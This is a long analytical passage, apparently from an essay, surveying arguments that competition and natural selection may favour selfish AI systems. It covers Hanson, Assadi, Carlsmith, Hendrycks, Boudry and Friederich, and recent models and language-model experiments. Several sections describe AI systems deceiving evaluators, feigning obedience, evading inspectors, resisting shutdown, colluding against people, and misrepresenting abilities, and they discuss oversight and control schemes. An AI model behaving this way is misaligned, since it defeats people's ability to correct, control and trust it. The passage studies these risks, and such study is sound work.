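Suppose G were greater than 1 at the edge. Some colonists could then pull ahead by launching a little sooner or aiming a little further and accepting fewer survivors. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. The process stops only when each colony produces, on average, exactly one successor, so a colony that launches a million seeds would typically lose all but one of them.

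Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes space colonists who spare almost nothing for luxuries and ignore the long-term condition of the places they pass through, because anyone who behaved differently has fallen behind. Hanson gives his combined assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. A strong central government could prevent this outcome by keeping all colonists' personalities nearly the same. But once varied colonists have travelled far enough, nobody behind them can catch or punish them.

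Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier. In the 1998 paper, Hanson expected very few colonists to remain there, and expected those few to be hurrying to catch up. He is more hopeful in the later chapter, where he argues that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who give up the race. These colonists could fill whole regions with life and hold their territory indefinitely, since conquering a developed oasis would take more resources than it yielded. Hanson calls their way of life "somewhat arbitrary", because the race hardly affects it. In this model, even if competition determines how colonists live at the frontier, it need not determine how most of space is used.

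The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, but one grows 1% less per generation because it spends something on art. It will be about 90% as large as its rival after ten generations, and 0.004% as large after a thousand. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts the number of generations in Hanson's model with that in its authors' earlier model of long-range colonisation. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, whereas colonists in the long-range model pass through few generations, and internal competition might then lead to other strategies.

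Hanson's second claim, about the present, appears in *Dreamtime drift*, a 2024 blog post that looks back at the 2009 essay from which Alexander took the phrase "dream time". Hanson thinks our distant ancestors lived near subsistence and behaved in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, and that our distant descendants will too. He thinks people now are rich enough to live long and happily while holding false beliefs and values that do not help them have more descendants. Groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community whose women averaged nine children in the research Bostrom cites, already grow much faster than their neighbours. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that mass-produced uploads would drive wages back down close to subsistence, where they have been for most of human history.

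That is essentially Bostrom's mechanism, but the two men judge the result differently. Bostrom regards a world without eudaemonic agents as a catastrophe, and compares admiring whatever proves fittest to admiring a plague that kills every mammal. Hanson says he neither praises nor criticises the frontier, and that his opinion would depend on the realistic alternatives. He thinks its colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". His recent concern is almost the reverse of Bostrom's. He worries that selection on cultures has become too weak to keep them adaptive, and in a later post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

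### Farming and three ways out

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* distinguishes whether anyone will choose the future from whether it will be good. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. A future can also include competition without being evolutionary, since people may set up markets and elections deliberately.

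The main historical example is farming. Farming fed more people per area of land than foraging did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the change if they had been given the choice. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

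Assadi presents this history as a plausible reading of the evidence. If it is right, competition can impose a way of life on nearly everyone for thousands of years. Yet industry later transformed farming societies too, so the outcome was not permanent. Assadi suggests that fast technological change protects choice today, because the requirements for success change before selection finishes acting on institutions. Many countries can therefore restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to finish.

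Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Governments might merge their powers gradually, or one country might conquer the rest after a sudden burst of growth. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar leap by a country starting at 15% might give it nearly all of the world's output. But no state has ever ruled the world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time life on earth has left.

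Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and drew lots for fishing spots. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Assadi imagines states doing something similar by placing large deposits in escrow, or by jointly building machines that enforce their treaties. The machines would have to be trustworthy, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that may be to check. Contestants wrote innocent-looking software for a nuclear inspection, and the winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

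The remaining possibility is a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its competitors because they cannot take what it has. Some Andaman Islanders still forage, perhaps because farmers for a long time had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies, which would protect each group from the rest. Hanson's colonists behind the frontier are protected in a similar way. Only a defensive advantage is a real exception to Bostrom's conclusion, since he would count both a world government and a sufficiently stable alliance as singletons.

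From these three conditions Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. Write E for such a future, W for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(E) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C, given no W) × P(no D, given no W and no C).

For illustration, suppose these probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The chance of having neither a world government nor strong coordination is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance of also lacking a defensive advantage is 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to stop competition. For the bound to be below 1% with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.215 or less. Assadi therefore thinks that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future needs to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

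The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. Assadi states this premise and defends it by saying that it is hard to see what else could prevent such a future. Let q be the probability that an evolutionary future follows when all three are absent. The bound is then 0.21 × q, which equals 0.21 only if q is 1. If q is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.105, and if q is unknown, the argument gives no minimum above zero. Several things could make q less than 1. The disadvantage of living well might be too small to matter over the available number of generations, or technology might keep changing what succeeds. Competition might also happen to favour a world that people would have chosen, which by definition would not be an evolutionary future.

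### When are good values at a disadvantage?

The size of q depends on whether caring about good things makes an agent less competitive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. He first distinguishes workers from the values that direct their work. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, humans will probably be uncompetitive at almost all work once AI is advanced enough, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems faithfully served them.

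Carlsmith then distinguishes two problems that he thinks Alexander conflates in his essay. The first is negative-sum competition, which includes multipolar traps such as arms races. All the parties want a way out, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them agree on one. The second, harder problem is that good values can lose even when nobody is wasting anything.

Whether they lose depends on whether agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would first gather resources as ruthlessly as the machine, and the two would differ only in what they finally did with them. A patient agent with almost any values can therefore compete as hard as any other. Assadi makes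 a similar point about groups that compete well until they are safe, and only then live as they wish.

Agents who enjoy leisure could work just as hard for now and enjoy themselves later, which is a serious objection to Bostrom's second scenario, in which they lose to agents who only work. For that to work, the race must end or defence must become easy, and the agents must still want leisure when that happens. Bostrom's concern about drifting values applies to this last condition, because Carlsmith sees a pressure on agents to start valuing power and growth for their own sake.

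Carlsmith uses the term "locust", which he came to regret during the talk, for an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as it can. If burning an entire galaxy would let a coloniser reach the next one 1% faster, a utilitarian and a paperclip maker would both refuse, since each needs the galaxy for something, but a locust would burn it. The others cannot negotiate with the locust either, because it has no wish to stop. Carlsmith says the size of the locust's advantage depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert.

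Other disadvantages resemble constraints that firms, states and AI systems accept today. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or win by methods that cause suffering. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may spend time on reflection that careless rivals skip. Patience does not remove these disadvantages, because an agent can postpone enjoying art until after the contest but has to follow a rule against deception during it. The strategy-stealing argument therefore supports the survival of good aims much better than the survival of limits on how an agent may pursue them. Such limits can still survive in environments where honesty earns trust or cheating is punished. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

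It is also unclear how bad a world of power-seeking agents would be. Such agents would need to be intelligent, and Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk published in 2026, discusses how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. A commenter on the forum version read the talk as suggesting that competition might favour friendship, love and play. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI system with more chips has less need of these because it can run more copies of itself to seize further resources. Nobody knows enough about consciousness or future economies to settle this. Carlsmith thinks we should not simply let unrestrained competition run, because it is plausible enough that the result would be terrible.

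### Could a singleton be worse?

Bostrom ends his paper by warning that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why such a regime could last. With no outside world for comparison, its rulers would see no evidence of a better way to live. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would make them safer. Hanson has separately suggested that a world government might decay, as old firms and legal systems do, because it would have no competitors to keep it in working order.

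Bostrom replies that a singleton could be minimal. It could leave most lives undisturbed and allow experiments, as long as it kept the power to step in if a development threatened its constitution. However, it would have to detect dangerous kinds of agent everywhere, tax or ban them, and defeat every internal challenge to its rules. A minimal singleton may interfere less from day to day, but its restraint would depend on whoever controlled these powers, which a tyrant would also want.

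Carlsmith compares the enforcers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because one of them was going to overthrow him. Carlsmith still believes that the best futures would require a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like agents. Whether restriction is worth the risk depends on how bad the alternatives are. On an invented scale, a singleton that protects what people value scores 1, continued competition scores 0.3, and a universe with nothing of value in it scores 0. If a failed singleton scores 0, creating one is better on average than continued competition when its chance of success exceeds 30%. If failure means a tyranny as bad as success is good (−1), the chance must exceed 65%.

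Pessimism about competition lowers both thresholds, while the populated regions Hanson describes behind the frontier would raise them. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting world government. States that sign a treaty but keep their own armies and courts have some means of resisting a tyrant, but they can also break the treaty.

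## Why might natural selection favour AI systems that work against people?

Bostrom and Hanson were writing about minds that may not exist for a long time. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies similar reasoning to the AI agents that companies and armed forces may use in the coming decades. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. If they are also more capable than people, he thinks people could lose control of their future.

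Hendrycks's conclusion is about the AI systems that spread furthest. He accepts that some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Many older accounts of AI risk instead describe a single system in a leading laboratory that acquires the wrong goal through a flaw in its training.

He uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, which doesn't require intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother will then mate again sooner, even if the lion doesn't intend to spread its genes. Likewise, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of people. A system that helps other AI systems but not people also counts as selfish.

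Such a broad definition makes the second premise easier to defend, but it also weakens the conclusion. An addictive app and a system that plots to disable its overseers are both selfish in this sense, but only the second resembles the catastrophe Hendrycks has in mind. His argument for catastrophe also requires that the systems be very capable and that their spread conflict with what people need.

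### How AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because their users want different things. An army, a manufacturer and a person looking for an assistant would each adapt a general model to their own purposes. Variety also has advantages. Farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. Similarly, a group of different models usually gives more accurate answers than any one of them.

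He argues that rapid progress does not prevent selection, because successive versions still resemble each other. Selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. A human generation takes decades, whereas an AI system could copy and edit its own code many times in an hour.

The remaining condition is differential fitness, and Hendrycks lists four traits that could help a system spread. The first is being useful. The second is merely appearing useful, which can help because trainers reward the answers they believe to be true, including some that are false. The third is being hard to switch off. A system built into a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to deactivate. The fourth is gaining money or influence, which lets a system do more for its owner and so gives the owner more reason to keep it.

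This shows that some selection will occur, but the first premise is that selection may dominate. Hendrycks thinks whether it does depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how intensely their users compete. He gives reasons to expect all three to be high, including a claim that competition has already eroded safety, but he does not measure their combined effect.

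*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most important selection pressure on today's leading systems. In training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on an objective. The report suggests that selection after release, when developers and users discard systems that perform badly, could become more relevant in future. If training is the most important pressure today, the people who choose its objectives have a good deal of influence over which traits AI systems acquire. Hendrycks would reply that competition largely dictates their choices, while Boudry and Friederich think that selection by people with foresight need not favour selfish traits.

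### The agent that avoids getting caught

The second premise rests largely on the first section's comparison of a law-abiding agent with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options. Hendrycks also describes an agent that risks getting caught whenever the fines do not exceed the profits.

Fines alone do not refute this reasoning. Suppose a crime earns G, and a regulator detects it with probability d and imposes a fine F. The crime is profitable on average only if G is greater than d × F. A larger fine makes fewer crimes profitable, but an agent that calculates correctly can decline the unprofitable ones, so being able to break the law never hurts it. This ability becomes a disadvantage if the agent misjudges the risk, or if others respond to its willingness to break the law, as the bank did in the first section. For example, inspectors might remove such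 agents from the market.

A rule that removes unconstrained systems can reverse the direction of selection, even if those systems remain just as useful to their owners. In the invented population from the first section, users copied unconstrained systems at 1.1 times the rate of constrained ones, which raised the unconstrained share from 50% to 72% in ten rounds. If inspectors also withdrew a tenth of the unconstrained systems each round, the relative growth rate of those systems would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share would fall from 50% to about 47% in ten rounds. Any withdrawal rate above one in eleven would make their share fall.

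Hendrycks would expect the systems to adapt. Following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that thousands of generations of punishment have not eliminated human aggression and deceit, because people with these tendencies restrain themselves when they might be caught. He also cites Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests.

We can add his reply to the example. Suppose one unconstrained system in a hundred is evasive at the start, so inspectors withdraw only 2% of evasive systems each round. Evasive systems then grow at 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 times the rate of constrained ones.

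| Rounds | Unconstrained share, no withdrawals | A tenth withdrawn each round | A tenth withdrawn, but a few systems evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 47% | 48% |
| 30 | 95% | 43% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 38% | 51% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 27% | 95% |

For about thirty rounds the inspectors seem to be winning, but the evasive systems are multiplying and eventually take over. The inspectors could prevent this by learning to also catch more than one in eleven of the evasive systems. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that evasion will improve faster than detection. His examples from biology and human history make this plausible, but they don't show that it holds for AI. Inspectors can copy an AI system, test it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, none of which Boehm's societies could do with a suspected cheat.

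### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks acknowledges these cases but argues that the mechanisms behind them would not protect people from advanced AI.

One mechanism that supports cooperation is reciprocity, in which an individual helps another in return for later help or a good reputation. This works only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks AI systems might trade favours with people while their abilities are similar, but would gain little from doing so once they were far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

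Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. The standard condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

r × b > c,

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. If helping costs one offspring and gives the relative three more, r must exceed one third. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion does not depend on it. Two copies of an AI model share nearly all their information, and neither shares much with a person, so kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another. He points out that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

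Some biologists think selection also acts on whole groups, because groups of cooperators defeat groups of cheats. But including people would give a group of AI systems an advantage only if the people contributed something. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack outsiders.

Finally, Hendrycks doubts that we can rely on highly intelligent systems to protect us by working out what is right and acting on it. He argues that this depends on all three of the following being true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and the systems choose to follow them. A utilitarian system, which tries to maximise total wellbeing, might replace people with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same energy. A system that followed Immanuel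 Kant's ethics might refuse to kill people or lie to them, but not care whether their lives went well.

These are good reasons not to expect AI systems to become kind to people on their own. But the arguments about reciprocity and groups assume that people no longer have anything AI systems need. As long as people own the computers and decide which systems run on them, they have a great deal to offer.

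### Remedies and hedges

Hendrycks proposes remedies at three levels. He says all have weaknesses and recommends combining them so that one may stop what another misses.

The first level is the objectives that developers give AI systems in training. These often reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle the same three targets for points and never finished the course. Hendrycks suggests that a system simulate a "moral parliament" to avoid being committed to one mistaken moral theory. Each theory would get delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, such as 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. The utilitarian delegates might then agree not to replace humanity, in exchange for a promise to make people's lives as good as possible.

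The second level is what happens inside a system. Developers could compare a system's statements with its internal beliefs, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions, or train other neural networks to search the system for hidden plans. Honesty checks could miss a harmful plan if the system sincerely believes the plan is safe. Hendrycks suggests that evolution could favour such self-deception, and mentions a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

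The third level is institutions, which matter because well-designed agents can still produce a result that nobody wants. He imagines wartime commanders who believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They might rationally accept the risk. His remedies include regulation modelled on aviation, treaties between states and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that would restrain any system trying to seize power. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might collude against people. He also suggests making the spread of AI systems depend on human wellbeing, but expects that AI systems would eventually evolve ways around this.

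Hendrycks ends by recommending more AI safety research and multilateral cooperation to remove competitive pressure. He also recommends against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is more cautious than its title, and most of these proposals would be pointless if the outcome could not be changed. Near the beginning, Hendrycks writes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection". In the conclusion, he allows that altruistic systems might be the fittest, or that people might always control which systems are fittest, though he considers both unlikely by default. He also says that we can escape the process now that we know about it.

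Hendrycks is much firmer elsewhere. In an appendix to the paper, he describes some misalignment between what AI systems pursue and what people want as inevitable. Hendrycks (2024) repeats this in slides, which also state that future AI agents "will have selfish tendencies". These statements are consistent with his more cautious ones if a little selfishness is unavoidable but a catastrophe is not, a distinction the paper's title doesn't make.

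In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) asks what an AI system has reason to care about when people can copy, pause or merge it. He proposes that an agent should weigh others' wellbeing by how closely they are connected to its own pattern of information. In 2023 he expected kin selection, which has a similar basis, to turn AI systems against people. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AI systems. In the 2023 paper he had already criticised technologists who would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. Removing competition would not be enough to prevent this danger, because it comes from what some people want.

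### Cowen's objection and the models since

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks's paper contained no formal model, noting that evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He said that a model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and most people do not try to hire ruthless assistants. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. Cowen dismissed two of Hendrycks's stories about perverse incentives as anomalous: a dog in Paris that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and residents of colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty. He thinks the cobra story is probably false. He also asked what justified Hendrycks's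 public estimate of a more than 80% chance of doom.

Hendrycks includes Cowen's first point, since he lists usefulness first among the traits that help a system spread. But without a model, readers cannot tell when being useful would outweigh appearing useful. Cowen's second point is weaker for very capable systems, because employers can reward good work only if they can recognise it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one receives. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power it receives. Harris shows that average fitness need not rise, and could fall towards zero, because a system's long-term success depends on what its descendants design. For instance, a lineage with a fitness of 1 in one generation and 9 in the next grows ninefold, while a lineage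 with a fitness of 2 in both grows only fourfold, although it starts ahead. Fitness does approach its highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors like itself.

Harris then considers deception. In an invented example, evaluators allocate computing power according to the sum of a system's real ability and its skill at deceiving them, each scored from 0 to 10. The most able honest system scores 10, while an equally able deceiver can score up to 20. Selection therefore favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task, where deceiving a human judge gains nothing. His argument supports Hendrycks's concern about systems that only appear useful, but it implies that the outcome depends on how people evaluate them.

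Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model the conflict between finishing a task and obeying a rule. All copies of an agent face the same choice in each generation. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If each successful copy produces two more, and a share p of the copies always chooses the task, the population grows in the long run by an average factor of

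2 × p^0.8 × (1 − p)^0.2

per generation. This is largest when p is 0.8, where the factor is about 1.21. At 0.99 it is about 0.79, so the population shrinks. If every copy chooses the task, they all die out the first time the environment rewards obedience.

An agent that pursues only its task is the fittest in a test environment that never rewards anything else, but it cannot survive where conduct sometimes matters. If the environment never rewards breaking a certain rule, selection favours agents that never break it. Brennan and colleagues also find that agents can learn the right balance from experience, though later training on tasks alone can undo this learning. The task-only agents die out suddenly only if every copy faces the same test at once. In a real market, some customers would reward obedience and others results, so these agents might lose ground rather than die out. A companion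 paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), distinguishes selection among existing systems from Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones have learned.

The model most relevant to reciprocity is in Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). The paper begins with a more hopeful passage from Butler's 1863 letter, which suggests that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us. In the model, some AI systems spend resources on helping people and others spend everything on copying themselves. Helping people in general gives a system no advantage over its rivals, because a more prosperous humanity can support all of them. But systems that share software or hardware may fail together, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. Although helping people slows a system's growth in normal times, selection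 can favour it because it improves the system's chances after a failure.

Lo and Zhao find two limits on this effect. Selection favours giving no help at all if people cannot tell accurately enough which systems have helped them, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves. Cowen's point about people copying what pleases them is therefore only partly right, and so is Hendrycks's claim that reciprocity will fail. People could also lose their influence gradually. A growing AI population would leave less human support for each system, and individuals might leave the work of checking AI systems to others. Very strong penalties can also make it more worthwhile to fake good behaviour than to behave well. Lo and Zhao assume that people would restore the systems that had helped them, but nobody yet knows whether they would.

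*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows selection at work in real language models. In the experiment, populations of twenty agents answered multiplication problems. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback.

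After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so charging for tokens also selected against accuracy. One surviving set of instructions in the second market included the line "Silence is mandatory". In a control group, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone did not cause the fall in the second market.

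Pilgrim and colleagues note that the cheap but useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish ones, although none of them was pursuing its own interest. The comparison is fair, but agents in the second market earned full payment even for wrong answers, which few real customers would give if they could check. The result is therefore most relevant to work that customers cannot or do not check. Selection was weaker in the first market, where an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt each round, compared with 1.99 in the second, but it still produced agents that served their customers well.

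Other experiments with language models have also had mixed results. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one by Ying and others in which agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions and began to misrepresent their abilities. They also describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another, and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Under the same rules, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study had no control group without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model wrote new strategies.

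## Does it matter that people choose which AI systems are copied?

The researchers in these experiments wrote the rules that determined which agents would multiply. Boudry and Friederich think people normally have this power over AI systems, and that Hendrycks takes too little account of it. They agree with him that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions are therefore not enough to predict selfishness.

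Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument depends on a change in what "natural selection" means. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection. But when he says that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he is describing blind selection, in which no one with foresight chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but matters a great deal for which traits to expect.

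Hendrycks can answer that people with foresight may still choose dangerous systems if these help them against their rivals. Darwin used the term unconscious selection for a process between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild, in which owners keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. Markets for AI can work similarly, because customers pick the assistant that does the job, and none of them decides what AI systems in general will be like in ten years. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can have unintended results, but they think regulation, liability and customers' wish for safety can still steer it, as happened in aviation and nuclear power. The traits people select for therefore matter more than the fact that people do the selecting.

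### How Darwinian is AI development?

The most Darwinian populations in Godfrey-Smith's framework evolve by many small, random variations, which parents pass on faithfully and which affect how well their offspring do. Marginal cases at the other end of his range include slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, and empires, which can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Boudry and Friederich use the framework to judge how Darwinian AI development is, and give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process.

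| Feature | Fully Darwinian populations | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely the deliberate work of engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including redesigns from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many lineages at once |
| What determines success | A blind environment | Mainly the choices of developers, buyers and regulators |

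On every row, AI development is some way from the fully Darwinian end. Boudry and Friederich conclude that "domestication" describes it better. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, while house cats are only partly so, since most of them choose their own mates. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models in the wild. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects such decisions to favour helpful systems, because one that failed to do what we want "would be severely unfit and soon die out".

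AI developers can also retrain a model and have every later copy inherit the new behaviour, whereas a dog's puppies do not inherit its training. In the invented population from the first section, developers who corrected one unconstrained copy in twenty slowly reduced the unconstrained share. Suppose that after each round of copying, they instead retrain a tenth of all the unconstrained systems to accept constraints. For every 100 systems at the start, copying increases the 50 unconstrained ones to 55 and leaves the 50 constrained ones unchanged. Retraining then makes 5.5 of the 55 constrained, leaving 49.5 unconstrained systems out of 105. The unconstrained share falls from 50% to 47.1% in one round, even though users still prefer unconstrained systems.

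In the Price equation, selection contributes 0.025 and retraining contributes 0.55 × (−0.1) = −0.055. At the same rates, the unconstrained share would be about 31% after ten rounds and 10% after fifty. If a tenth of the unconstrained systems were withdrawn each round instead, as the inspectors did in the previous section, the share would be 47% after ten rounds. Retraining works faster because each corrected system adds to the constrained population.

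The example leaves out the commercial risk to developers. Users prefer the systems as they are, so a firm that retrains its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bostrom's warning that selection can re-emerge at a higher level, between countries, also applies to firms. Domesticating AI systems may therefore require a rule that binds all developers.

### Domesticated but dangerous

Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" AI systems can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and these dogs occasionally attack their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would also be domesticating them, so human control over copying protects the public only if the people in control want to protect it.

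Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would compete for computing time and money if they copied themselves unsupervised, with some variation among the copies. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. The winners might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Domingos imagines people setting up such a contest deliberately, with millions of robots fighting inside a walled jungle for control of the factory that builds their successors. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that someone will set up a contest of this kind, or that AI systems will escape by accident.

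A clever system that understood people were selecting for obedience might also pretend to be obedient until nobody could stop it. Boudry and Friederich object that using deception to explain selfishness is circular, since a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them. For natural selection to produce deception, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding. This is a good objection to that explanation, but it doesn't rule out training producing deceptive systems in some other way. Boudry and Friederich accept that such systems could cause a catastrophe, though they would not call it Darwinian.

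Engineers understand the inner workings of AI models poorly, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this does not make selection blind, since breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. However, they also mention that potato breeders often produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene. This makes their answer less reassuring, because it shows that people can select carefully for one trait and get another.

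### The exchange over evolvable AI

That problem is central to *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the open environment. According to Open Forum's *The Evolution of AI*, they accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep breeder-like control.

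They doubt that this control will last. *AI Species Evolving Like Organisms May Soon Emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why they think the comparison with farm animals fails. Breeders selected cows and wheat for traits that did not affect the breeders' ability to control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

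People's choices could make hard-to-control AI systems more common even if nobody wants that, as an invented example shows. Of 100 AI systems, 50 score well on a test of ability and 50 score badly. Thirty of the high scorers are hard to control, compared with 20 of the low scorers. Developers discard the low scorers and make two copies of each high scorer. The share of systems that are hard to control rises from 50% to 60%, although the developers looked only at ability. To keep it at 50%, they would have to find and remove ten of the 30 hard-to-control high scorers before copying.

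The effect depends on how closely ability and disobedience go together, and on whether developers also select for obedience. Dog breeders could see which puppies bit people, but developers of advanced AI may have more trouble seeing which systems would disobey in untested situations.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They recommend central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". In the retraining example, developers missed nine in ten unconstrained systems and still reduced the share of such systems, which suggests that incomplete control can be enough. But the example leaves out evasive systems like those that outlasted the inspectors in the previous section.

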